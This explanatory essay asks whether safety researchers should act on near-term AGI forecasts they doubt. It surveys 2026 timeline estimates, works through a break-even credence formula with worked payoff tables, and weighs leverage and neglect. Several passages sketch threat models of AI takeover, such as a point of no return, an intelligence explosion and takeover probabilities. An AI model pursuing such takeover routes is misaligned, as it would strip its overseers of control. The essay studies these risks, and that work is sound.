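# Should researchers act on a belief in near-term AGI that they do not share?

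## The question and current beliefs about when AGI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who study AI disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and the timing affects which safety research is useful. A research programme that needs ten years to produce results does little good if AGI arrives in three, while a quick fix to this year's systems may do little good if AGI arrives in thirty and works on other principles.

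Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI risk researcher who later worked at OpenAI and now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, raised this question on the forum LessWrong in November 2020. In *How can I bet on short timelines* (2020), he gave about a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, meaning the moment after which people like him could no longer do much about how things turned out. He wanted knowledge and help more than money. He thought many very capable people shared his goals, but most of them were working on other things. He believed this was mostly because they disagreed with him about what needed doing, largely because they expected advanced AI later than he did. He asked how he might get them to act on his view for a few years, and suggested an exchange of labour. Most of the answers dealt with shares, loans and funding, but the one he found most helpful listed kinds of work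 that would still matter if AGI came early. Later that month he wrote in a second post, *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), that he was "mildly disappointed" in the replies to the first.

Someone he approached might respect him, think he is probably wrong about the date, and already have a project of their own. Should they drop that project for work that makes most sense if he is right?

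Whether to act on a belief in near-term AGI is a separate question from whether AGI is near and whether the doubter should come to believe that it is. Nobody can wait to know for certain when AGI will arrive before choosing a project. What the doubter should believe depends on the evidence, including the evidence that a well-informed person disagrees. Whether to act depends on the stakes and alternatives as well as on probability. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the case of a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor has no reason to believe that it will erupt, but would be irresponsible to carry on as if it won't. Conversely, a researcher convinced that AGI is two years away may rightly continue their current work if nothing they could start now would be ready in time.

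### Two researchers, and the terms they need

Suppose two AI safety researchers are debating this question in December 2026. The doubtful researcher thinks there is a 15% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2031. The other, a colleague, puts the chance at 50% and wants help. Both estimates account for anything that might delay AGI, including a deliberate pause.

The percentages are credences, the probabilities a person gives to claims. A credence of 15% is a little less than the chance of rolling a six with a fair die, so the doubtful researcher is far from ruling out early AGI. A person's AI timelines are their credences across all possible dates. The doubtful researcher might put 15% on the years to 2031, 40% on the fifteen years after that, and the rest on later dates or never. The colleague has short timelines, which here means putting much of the probability within about the next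 five years. "Short" used to mean a longer period. Kokotajlo called his timelines short in 2020, when his date was ten years away, and Ord, drawing on an essay by Helen Toner, notes that the word used to cover ten to twenty years, a span that many of today's sceptics would accept.

A researcher's inside view is what they believe from their own reasoning about AI, before adjusting for what others think. The 15% and the 50% are both inside views. Deference is moving one's credence towards another person's because that person holds it. If the doubtful researcher went from 15% to 25% only because a trusted colleague is at 50%, that ten-point increase would be deference. Deference can shift a forecast in both directions at once. A commenter under the forum version of Ord's essay reported that deferring to others had made their distribution a bit wider, which moved their median later and also raised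 their probability of very early arrival.

The point of no return may come well before AGI does anything dramatic. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo describes three ways this could happen. A superhuman system might still be confined to a laboratory while nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue what its makers intend), and rivals might be too close to building their own to be convinced of the danger in time. Weaker systems might have become so profitable that political opposition to slowing down is already too strong. AI persuasion tools might have made public debate so tribal that no government or company will listen to a warning. He allows that influence may decline over several years, and may have started to do so already. This is the deadline that matters for someone choosing a project, and an AGI forecast is only a rough guide to it.

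Leverage is how much good a unit of work does if a given timeline turns out to be correct, regardless of how probable that timeline is. A test for dangerous behaviour that fits today's models has high leverage if AGI comes in 2028 and probably little if it comes in 2045. The reverse is true of training new doctoral students. In his 2020 post, Kokotajlo claimed that people have more influence over what happens if AGI comes early, and so should give that case more weight than its probability alone would justify.

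A project's expected value depends on both credence and leverage, so two projects will usually have equal expected value at some probability of early AGI, called the break-even credence. If it were 30% for a choice facing both researchers, then by their own estimates the doubtful one should keep to the slower project and the colleague should take the urgent one. If it were 10%, both should take the urgent one, and they would not need to settle their disagreement about dates.

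Acceptance means using a claim as a premise in one's work without necessarily believing it. An engineer who sizes a drain for the worst storm in a century accepts that storm as a premise without expecting it this year. The doubtful researcher could similarly write a plan that begins "suppose AGI arrives in 2029" while keeping their probability estimate at 15%.

### Why a timeline is not a date

People who discuss AGI timelines tend to give a single year, and Ord's essay is largely an argument against this habit. His best example is Kokotajlo, one of the best-known holders of short timelines. In the distribution that Ord reproduced in March 2026, for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and the middle 80% of his probability ran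 from 2027 to after 2050. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Someone who planned only for the next term because it is the most likely would be planning for a case that Kokotajlo thought would probably not happen.

The median is later than the most likely year because AGI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long tail. This difference has already caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published and that their medians were somewhat later.

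Ord gives two reasons why nearly everyone should have a broad distribution over when AGI will arrive. First, informed people disagree, and anyone who gives a narrow range of years must think some of them very unlikely to have the better judgment. Second, many of those people have broad distributions themselves, so even forecasts with very different medians overlap a good deal. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their curves had much the same shape, stretched by different amounts.

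The argument works well against false precision. It does less to settle the two researchers' disagreement, since a distribution can be broad and still put half its probability before 2032, as Kokotajlo's did in the spring. A broad distribution is a reason for the doubtful researcher not to treat 15% as zero and for the colleague not to treat 50% as certainty, but it doesn't establish what the probability should be.

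It is also unclear what counts as AGI arriving. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see that their path goes through it and can sensibly pack a rope, but once they reach the thin mist at its edge, they may disagree about whether they have entered it. In March he thought AI had reached this misty stage, and he mentioned a *Nature* piece from the previous month which argued that existing systems already counted as AGI. His own forecasts use a higher bar, which he calls transformative AI. This is AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, he said he chose this threshold because it tracks the date by which work has to have had its effect.

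### What forecasters believed at the end of 2026

Other forecasters chose different thresholds, so their numbers are hard to compare. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists half a dozen things that "timelines" can measure, among them the time until a system with certain abilities exists, until it changes the physical world, until humans no longer take part in AI research, and until the point of no return.

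The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. A superhuman AI researcher is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human research team without it. A top-expert-dominating AI, which is much closer to AGI as defined here, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the three, then gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, chiefly because the evaluation group METR had estimated that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's own AI development.

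Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). By superintelligence he meant systems that are much better than humans at almost everything and that humans would have very little chance of controlling. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%.

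Later in November, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo spoke with Erdil, who is now a researcher at Google DeepMind and has long been a leading proponent of later dates. They mainly discussed the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI research, the better AI improves it further, and many years of progress happen in a few months without a large increase in chips or data. Erdil put the probability of this happening in the next three years at 10 to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

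A standing panel of experts gives much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) polls AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction) every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

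| Who, and when | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel, 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence beyond human control | About 1 in 3 within a year, if development does not slow |
| Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
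| Kokotajlo, speaking to Patel, 27 November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | Over 50% within about three years |
| Erdil, in the same conversation | Intelligence explosion | 10–20% within about three years |
| Erdil, in the same conversation | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Ord, March 2026, median repeated in July | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| LEAP experts, in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April–May 2026 | AGI, as the institute defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a quarter of the probability by 2039 |
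| LEAP superforecasters, same survey | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

Ord's figures and both LEAP rows predate the autumn's results, including METR's estimate, so they don't show what forecasters thought after seeing those results. The median expert in the LEAP survey expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the year-end forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly everyone had also expected the previous eighteen months of progress to be slower than they were.

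The panel's 2050 figure is also conditional. A panelist who gave both median answers would put the probability of AGI at about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The institute asked when most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which may be after it arrives. Questions of this form have caused confusion before. Readers objected to how *Introducing LEAP* presented the answers to one such question, and the institute revised the text.

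The 2027 and 2050 forecasts differ partly because they use different thresholds for AGI. An AI could take over research inside one company in 2027 and still be years from beating professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price. Ord told Wiblin that one reason to expect such a lag is that a newly trained superintelligence might resemble a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience senior jobs demand. Gaining that experience could take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. Kokotajlo expects AI's remaining weaknesses, such as its need for so much data, to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is automated. A common definition would therefore bring the forecasts closer together, but forecasters would still disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development.

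Both researchers' estimates fall well within this range. The doubtful researcher's 15% by the end of 2031 is close to the 20% chance Ord gave in March to transformative AI within five years, and is probably higher than the typical LEAP expert would have given in the spring. The colleague, at 50%, expects AGI somewhat later than Kokotajlo currently does.

Kokotajlo and Erdil, whose stated forecasts are further apart, agreed in their conversation with Patel that the difference between their probabilities is not huge and that the world needs a sensible plan either way. But Kokotajlo and his co-forecasters call it urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They also disagree about how well future AIs are likely to treat people. Kokotajlo's 2020 explanation that his colleagues worked on other things largely because of their timelines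 may therefore have been too simple, because a researcher who doubts near-term AGI can have reasons for not acting on it that would remain even if their timelines changed.

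## Calculating which project a credence supports

The doubtful researcher cannot choose between two projects using only a 15% credence in AGI by the end of 2031. The researcher also has to estimate what each project would achieve if AGI came early and if it came late.

### The break-even credence

Suppose the colleague wants help with tests for dangerous behaviour in the models that companies will release over the next two years. This is the early project. The late project is the one the doubtful researcher already has, a theory of how learning systems acquire goals, which needs about ten years of work. In arbitrary units of good done, the two projects yield:

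| | AGI by the end of 2031 | AGI later, or never |
|---|---|---|
| Early project | 4 | 1 |
| Late project | 1 | 2 |

Each project would have some value even if AGI arrived on the other timeline. A half-finished theory might still help someone in 2030. If AGI is late, the tests will be obsolete, but work on them will have built a research community that can turn to other problems, as Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) points out. The numbers in this calculation are invented, and researchers dispute how large such payoffs are.

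Let p be the credence in early AGI. Let a be the early project's advantage if AGI is early, which is 4 − 1 = 3, and let b be the late project's advantage if AGI is late, which is 2 − 1 = 1. Someone who picks the early project gains a with probability p and gives up b with probability 1 − p. The early project is therefore the better choice when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (a + b) > b, so the break-even credence is

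b / (a + b)

In the example, the break-even credence is 25%. At a credence of 15%, the early project has an expected value of 0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.45 units and the late one 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 1.85, so the doubtful researcher should decline the early project. At 50%, the figures are 2.5 and 1.5, so the colleague should go ahead with it. The two can rationally choose different projects even if they agree on every number in the table.

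The doubtful researcher would accept only if a were more than 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, times as large as b. In the table it is only three times b. The required ratio rises to 9 at a credence of 10% and 19 at 5%.

Doctors have used the same formula for decades. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced it in 1975 for deciding whether to treat patients who might have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with a and H with b gives b/(a + b). If a drug's benefit is nine times its harm, a doctor should give it to any patient with more than a 10% chance of having the disease, including many who probably don't have it.

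As in the medical version, the payoffs must not depend on the probability. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of double counting, which happens when the same outcome helps to define both the payoff and the probability. The doubtful researcher would make a similar mistake by lowering the early project's payoff from 4 to 2 because AGI probably won't come early, and then multiplying it by 15%.

The break-even credence also depends on the person, as well as on the pair of projects. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* (2026) that staff at leading AI companies should concentrate more on very short timelines, and school students on longer ones, even if they all have the same credences. A sixteen-year-old can do little about AGI in 2029 whichever path they take, so *a* is small for them.

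### When a disagreement about dates makes no difference

Two people should choose differently only if the break-even credence lies between their own credences. With a break-even of 25%, people with credences of 30% and 90% should both take the early project, but people at 20% and 30% should take different ones. The doubtful researcher and the colleague can check this before they argue about dates. Their disagreement affects the choice only if a is between b and 5.7 times b. Above that range both should take the early project, and below it both should take the late one.

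This also limits how much effort either of them should spend on forecasting. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two further thresholds for doctors who could order another test before deciding whether to treat. The test is worthwhile only if the patient's probability of disease falls between them. Outside that range, the result would not change the treatment enough to justify the test's cost and risk. A month spent studying AI forecasts is worth most to someone whose credence is near 25%, and probably nothing to someone at 2%.

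Sometimes there is no break-even credence, because one project is better whether or not AGI is near. *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, a 2022 forum post by someone then doing policy work at OpenAI, argues that this is normal. It says that timelines of one year and a hundred years would call for different actions, but that across a more reasonable range the same work is needed: more rigorous risk assessment, competent people in companies and governments, a start on serious regulation, and basic safety research. The author and their colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare very much. *Enough about AI timelines*, a 2025 post by the leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, goes further and advises people to pick an intervention that works on any timeline.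 It argues that a plan that changes with every new forecast was too fragile to begin with.

This is more convincing for broad kinds of work than for the choice of a particular project. "Get competent people into government" is good advice on most timelines, but someone who follows it must still decide whether to apply now or take a degree first. Robustness also isn't worth much by itself. Suppose a third project yielded 1.5 units no matter when AGI arrived. It would be perfectly robust, but nobody should choose it, because at every credence either the early or the late project has an expected value of at least 1.75.

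### Planning across several dates

Dividing the future into "early" and "late" is crude. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a forum post from 2023, sets out an exercise that uses more dates. The post was meant for newcomers who came to believe in short timelines and dropped everything for urgent research, often without the experience to add much to it. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for whichever option makes a quantity largest.) The exercise has four steps:

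1. Write down your credences that AGI will arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. For each date, write down what you would do if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each of the three plans would reduce the risk of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each plan's impact by the credence for its date, and work towards the plan with the largest product.

In the two-date example, the doubtful researcher's products are 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 for the early project and 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 for the late one. The colleague's are 2 and 1. Both make the same choices as before. For a third person at 30%, however, the products favour the late project by 1.4 to 1.2, while the full expected values favour the early one by 1.9 to 1.7. The exercise has a break-even of one third instead of a quarter because it scores each plan only in the world it was designed for. It leaves out the 1 that each project yields in the other world.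 At 30%, this omission lowers the early project's score by 0.7 and the late project's by only 0.3, because late AGI is more likely.

The complete method is to multiply each plan's payoff at every date by the credence for that date, then add up the results for each plan. Delaney agrees that this is right in theory. But with three plans and three dates, it needs nine payoffs, all of them guesses, while the exercise needs only three. A person choosing a first job might reasonably start with the exercise and do the full calculation only if two plans come out close.

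The "~" in the post's title allows someone who dislikes the risk of achieving very little to mix elements of several plans instead of choosing the top one. If half the time produced half the results, the doubtful researcher could split the week evenly between the two projects and achieve 2.5 units if AGI is early and 1.5 if it is late. The expected value would drop from 1.85 to 1.65, but the worst case would rise from 1 to 1.5.

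Readers of the post found other gaps. One, who put most of their probability on AGI arriving within five years, thought the suggested dates would mislead people like them, and the author replied that anyone could substitute other years. Another pointed out that planning as if the date were certain leaves out the value of learning more about it. Some work teaches a researcher a lot about how fast AI is moving, or about how useful they would be in an emergency, which improves their next decision. A third suggested comparing sequences, such as working on an urgent project until 2027 and reconsidering if AGI has not arrived by then. Each point changes the payoffs that go into the formula but leaves the formula itself intact.

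### Planning for the median year

Planning as if AGI will arrive in the median year of one's timelines, a common shortcut, can lead a researcher to choose the project with the lower expected yield. The doubtful researcher puts 15% on the years to 2031 and 40% on the fifteen years after that, so the median falls around the start of 2045 if the 40% is spread evenly. Planning for 2045 means choosing the late project however much the early one could achieve. But if the early project yielded 8 units in the early case instead of 4, the break-even credence would be 12.5% and the researcher should switch to the early project, with 2.05 expected units against 1.85 for the late one.

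Planning for a different percentile doesn't solve the problem. Delaney thinks the arguments for acting on shorter timelines are somewhat stronger and suggests planning for the 30th percentile, while calling this very simplistic. For the doubtful researcher, the 30th percentile falls around 2037, which is still late.

A post on the blog Multiplier (2026) works through a career decision in which the answer depends on the method of calculation. Someone could start an entry-level policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, which would make them 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the assumed median, the options tie, because seven years of work at the ordinary rate equals five years at 1.4 times that rate. Spreading the arrival date over four-year periods puts the degree slightly ahead. Its lead grows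 when the author weights each period by the share of important decisions about AI likely to fall in it: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later.

The author then weights work by leverage, counting work before 2029 three times as much as work between 2029 and 2036, and work after 2036 a third as much. Rescaled to add up to 100, the weights become 44, 24, 19 and 13, and the student would miss the whole of the first 44. Up to 2036, the degree is now worth about 60 units (1.4 × 43) against 87 for starting at once, so starting at once is clearly better. The author adapted the leverage multipliers from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey, and says they may be "totally wrong". This rough guess about leverage decided the result. Replacing the median with a distribution improved the method but changed the result only a little.

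A related belief is that work counts for nothing unless it is finished by the median date. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the PauseAI US leader describes people who abandon a project because it might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for a faster one that usually turns out worse. They ignore what the first project would have achieved along the way and the possibility that AGI comes after the median date. A commenter who otherwise disagreed with the post accepted that people plan too much around a median year.

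Ord once made a version of this mistake about his own work. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought he had no time to write another, since a book needs about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so even if a late book were worthless, the project would keep 80% of its value. At a 50% chance, it would keep half. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times as valuable as their second best, so it can remain the best after either reduction. He guesses that an option that needs five to ten years to have an effect would remain the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. He also allows that direct work on AI safety may be worth more now, while few people do it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

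### Choosing payoffs to suit the conclusion

The payoffs are easy to bias because nobody can look them up. If the early project yielded 7 units in the early case instead of 4, the break-even credence would fall from 25% to about 14%, and the doubtful researcher should accept. A colleague who badly wants help could convince themselves that the payoff is 7, and a researcher who is fond of their theory could convince themselves that it is 3. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* warns against altering one's credences to rationalise a preferred plan. The warning is more urgent for payoffs, because a researcher can at least check a credence against published forecasts. The early project's payoff should also be what this particular researcher would achieve, since they may work less well on a premise they doubt.

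Honest errors in the estimates also distort the choice of project. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, an essay from the blog Thing of Things, describes the "optimizer's curse". Every estimate of how much good an action would do contains errors, and the action with the highest estimate probably ranks first partly because of errors in its favour. The more speculative the estimate, the further the action is likely to fall short of it. A researcher who compares ten possible projects and picks the one with the largest product should therefore expect it to do less good than calculated, particularly if its payoff was the hardest to estimate.

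As a partial safeguard, the two researchers can fill in the table separately before either calculates the break-even credence. If the doubtful researcher's 15% is below the break-even for both sets of payoffs, the choice of project is settled for now. If it is below one and above the other, they have learned that they disagree about the payoffs as well as about when AGI will arrive.

### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

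The formula seems to let anyone who describes a large enough disaster direct everybody else's work. If a were a million times b, the break-even credence would be about one in a million, and almost anyone who couldn't rule out early AGI would have to drop their current work. This reasoning goes back to Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs the finite sacrifices of living as a Christian.

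However, the credences at issue between the doubtful researcher and the colleague run from about 10% to 50%, far above one in a million, and people reason about such chances every day. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* puts the chance that humanity goes extinct within ten years at perhaps 1%, which is far below what many people in AI safety say but still about the chance that a person has red hair. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a 2022 forum post, proposes one in a million as a very conservative limit above which the worry doesn't apply. Airlines train every pilot for engine failure, even though a jet engine fails only about once in 400,000 flight hours.

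Huge stakes do not change the break-even credence if they apply equally to early and late AGI, because it depends only on the ratio of a to b. If the survival of humanity is at stake whenever AGI arrives, every number in the table should be multiplied by the same enormous factor, and the break-even stays at 25%. It would approach zero only if a researcher could do vastly more good in the early case than in the late one.

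Critics have replied that the tiny probability is elsewhere in the argument. A commenter on the 2022 post could not put good bounds on the odds that a year of their own work would prevent a catastrophe. Their estimate multiplied about five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten, and if every quantity were off by that much in the same direction, the product would be off by a factor of 100,000. A commenter on the Thing of Things essay assigned the small probability to the claim that the future will contain astronomical numbers of people.

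One answer is to ask whether the work of the whole group, and not only that of one member, has a reasonable chance of making a difference. The philosopher Petra Kosonen gives this answer, according to a forum summary of her paper on tiny probabilities and the far future. She estimates conservatively that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, notes in a forum comment that people don't usually describe voting as Pascalian, or entering a lottery with favourable odds and a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning.

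These replies are about whether to work on AI safety at all, which both researchers already do. One person's work has only a small chance of being decisive, whether it is on the theory of goals or on the tests, so this gives the doubtful researcher no reason to prefer either project unless the chance is much smaller for one of them.

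## Estimating whether work aimed at early AGI achieves more

The payoffs in the example were invented, and they rested on the assumption that work does more good if AGI comes early. The tests yielded 4 units in their best case and the theory only 2 in its own. Many people who expect AGI soon believe this about real work too. This belief is the basis of what Kokotajlo's *How can I bet on short timelines* calls "a wager for short timelines", the rule that people should act as if early AGI were more likely than it is.

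Someone can follow this rule without deceiving themselves about the date. If a unit of work does k times as much good when AGI is early, a person whose credence is p should give the early case a weight of

p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

With k at 3, the doubtful researcher's 15% gets a weight of 35%. The weight reaches 50% only when k is about 5.7. This weight is for choosing projects, and the forecast stays at 15%. A researcher who replaced the 15% with 35% and also entered a higher payoff for the early project would count the same influence twice.

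The strength of the wager therefore depends on k, which Kokotajlo did not claim to know. In the same month, November 2020, he asked forum readers *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* He wrote that he and his colleagues were very unsure how the considerations balanced.

### Fewer people will have worked on the problem

People who work on safety today will have done a large share of all the work done before AGI if it arrives in 2029, but if it arrives in 2045, many others will probably have joined them. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this argument from neglect. It assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten, so each doubling of the total work has about the same chance of being the one that solves it. Going from 100 to 200 researcher-years then helps as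 much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which makes a single researcher-year worth ten times as much at the lower total.

Cotton-Barratt compared AI that comes "soon", by about 2035, with AI that comes in the following fifty years. The median guess among colleagues he asked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was that the later problem would receive ten times as much work in total. He also allowed for nearsightedness, his term for people seeing more clearly what will be useful soon. The median guess was that this made work on the early problem 1.5 times as relevant. Multiplying the two gives a k of 15. If each project were worthless in the other case, the break-even credence would be about 6%, and the doubtful researcher should join the colleague.

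His second model gives a much smaller k because work today can attract and train people who do more work later. If the total work on each problem grows exponentially, driven by the work already done, one per cent more work today means one per cent more at every later date. k then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, not on when the deadline falls. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives a k of 3 and a break-even of 25%, so the doubtful researcher should keep to the theory.

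Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. Where a project falls in that range depends on how much further work it generates. Tests for this year's models probably bring in few people, while a new research field may bring in hundreds. All of the inputs are guesses. Only five people guessed each of the ratios behind k, and their answers for the amount of later work ranged from 1.4 to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt warns that using a different person's guesses could reverse the conclusion. The guesses are also eleven years old, and the two researchers are comparing different periods.

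It is also unclear how neglected early AGI still is. Ord thinks governments and most academics do too little to prepare for it, but that people who already work on AI risk hedge strongly against it and may even be betting on it. A commenter on the forum version of his essay disagreed, and thought too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few to buy more time. The commenter had also seen almost no research on AI's other problems that asked how anyone would solve them if AGI came early. Both could be right about different kinds of work, so the doubtful researcher needs to know how many people are writing tests for dangerous behaviour, not just how many work in the field. Very late AGI may be neglected as well. One answer to Kokotajlo's question suggested that after a long slump in AI, people might have stopped thinking about the subject or dismissed those who worry about it as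 doomsayers.

### Early AGI is easier to plan for and probably more dangerous

If AGI comes within a few years, today's leading companies will probably build it with methods that resemble today's. Delaney counts this predictability as a reason to act on shorter timelines, because people who understand the world better can act more effectively. Safety researchers also have contacts at these companies, and some work there. They would probably have less influence if a government took over development, or if the leading projects were in China.

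By contrast, Ord points out that nine years before his essay there were no large language models. In another nine years there could be different leading companies, double-digit unemployment and a public with strong feelings about AI. A researcher can't do much today to prepare for a particular version of that world. In his comment on the forum version, Greenblatt adds that people find it easier to think concretely about a problem that is close, and he expects this to make their work better.

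The argument from risk is that work aimed at early AGI can achieve more because early AGI is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30% if AGI comes early and 5% if it comes late. For a doubtful researcher who gives early AGI a 15% chance, the early case contributes 4.5 percentage points of takeover risk (0.15 × 30) and the late case about 4.3 (0.85 × 5). Just over half of the risk would then come from a case the researcher considers improbable. Greenblatt similarly said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the safety community had focused too much on overly optimistic worlds, when much of the risk lies in desperate ones.

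However, there may be little anyone can do about a large risk. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model the chance of success as an S-shaped function of how prepared people are. A little more preparation helps a great deal in the middle of the curve, but barely helps at the bottom, where success is very unlikely, or near the top, where it is already likely. Work aimed at early AGI achieves more if early AGI would put the world in the middle of the curve and late AGI would put it near the top. If early AGI would instead put the world at the bottom, even someone who expects AGI soon should prepare for the chance that it comes late.

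Cook and Corlouer found that this reverse wager is only occasionally worthwhile. It requires poor current odds, steep gains achievable within a few decades, and a low chance that some other disaster makes the preparation useless. Influence over AI developers must also either stay attainable or not matter much.

Leverage may also vary a lot within the early period. One person who answered Kokotajlo's question expected to have little influence if advanced AI came within four years, so they gave more weight to later dates. The doubtful researcher's 15% covers the five years to the end of 2031, but if AGI arrived in 2027, a researcher who changed projects in December 2026 would have hardly any time to learn the new work.

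### How well work keeps its value if the date is wrong

In his comment, Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early AGI to keep its value fairly well if AGI is late, and thinks work aimed at late AGI keeps less of its value if AGI is early. In the running example, the tests yield 1 unit if AGI is late, compared with 2 for the theory. If the tests yielded 1.5, the break-even would drop from 25% to 14%, and the doubtful researcher should just about switch. Adding the same 0.5 units to the theory's value if AGI is early would only raise the break-even to 29%. For someone who thinks early AGI is improbable, the most important estimate is how much the work aimed at early AGI will be worth if AGI is late.

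Besides a research community, the tests could leave behind methods that apply to later systems and working relationships with companies. But the more closely the work fits current models, the less of it is likely to remain useful if AI systems come to be built differently. For this reason, Ord recommends less enthusiasm for approaches tailored to the details of today's world.

Work that assumes early AGI can also do harm if AGI comes late. A company that argues AGI is coming anyway, and that it should lead in order to make it safe, may speed up the whole industry. Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort might convey too much confidence that AI was coming soon. If AI then failed to arrive on schedule, it might be harder to get attention for late AI, which he considered more likely. He thought people could guard against this. Greenblatt agrees that people who focus on early AGI should consider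 such harms, but expects them usually to be small. He bases this on experience, and neither he nor his critics count how many past projects kept or lost their value.

Greenblatt concludes that most people, or at least most of the talent, should focus on early AGI. His conclusion depends on his credence as well as on leverage. When he wrote the comment, he gave about a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. At that credence, k only has to exceed 1. The doubtful researcher could agree with him that early AGI offers more leverage, put k at 4, and still decline to focus on it.

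### How much a future without takeover is worth

The arguments so far concern how much a person can reduce the risk of disaster. In the January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the calculation should also include how good the future would be if disaster were avoided. Preventing a takeover does more good if a better future follows, and how good that future would be may depend on when AGI arrives.

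They compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. They also separate two ways of doing good. The first is to reduce the risk of takeover, and its value is

(reduction in takeover risk) × (value of the future if there is no takeover)

The second is to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by making it harder for a small group to seize power with the help of AI. Its value is

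(improvement in that future) × (probability of avoiding takeover)

In an appendix, Taylor and MacAskill each estimate the value of a future without takeover. They assume nearly all of the expected value comes from the chance of a "near-best" future, and that the world will reach one only if it gets past four obstacles. Each probability in the table is conditional on the world having avoided takeover and got past the obstacles in the rows above. Taylor's figure comes first in each cell.

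| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
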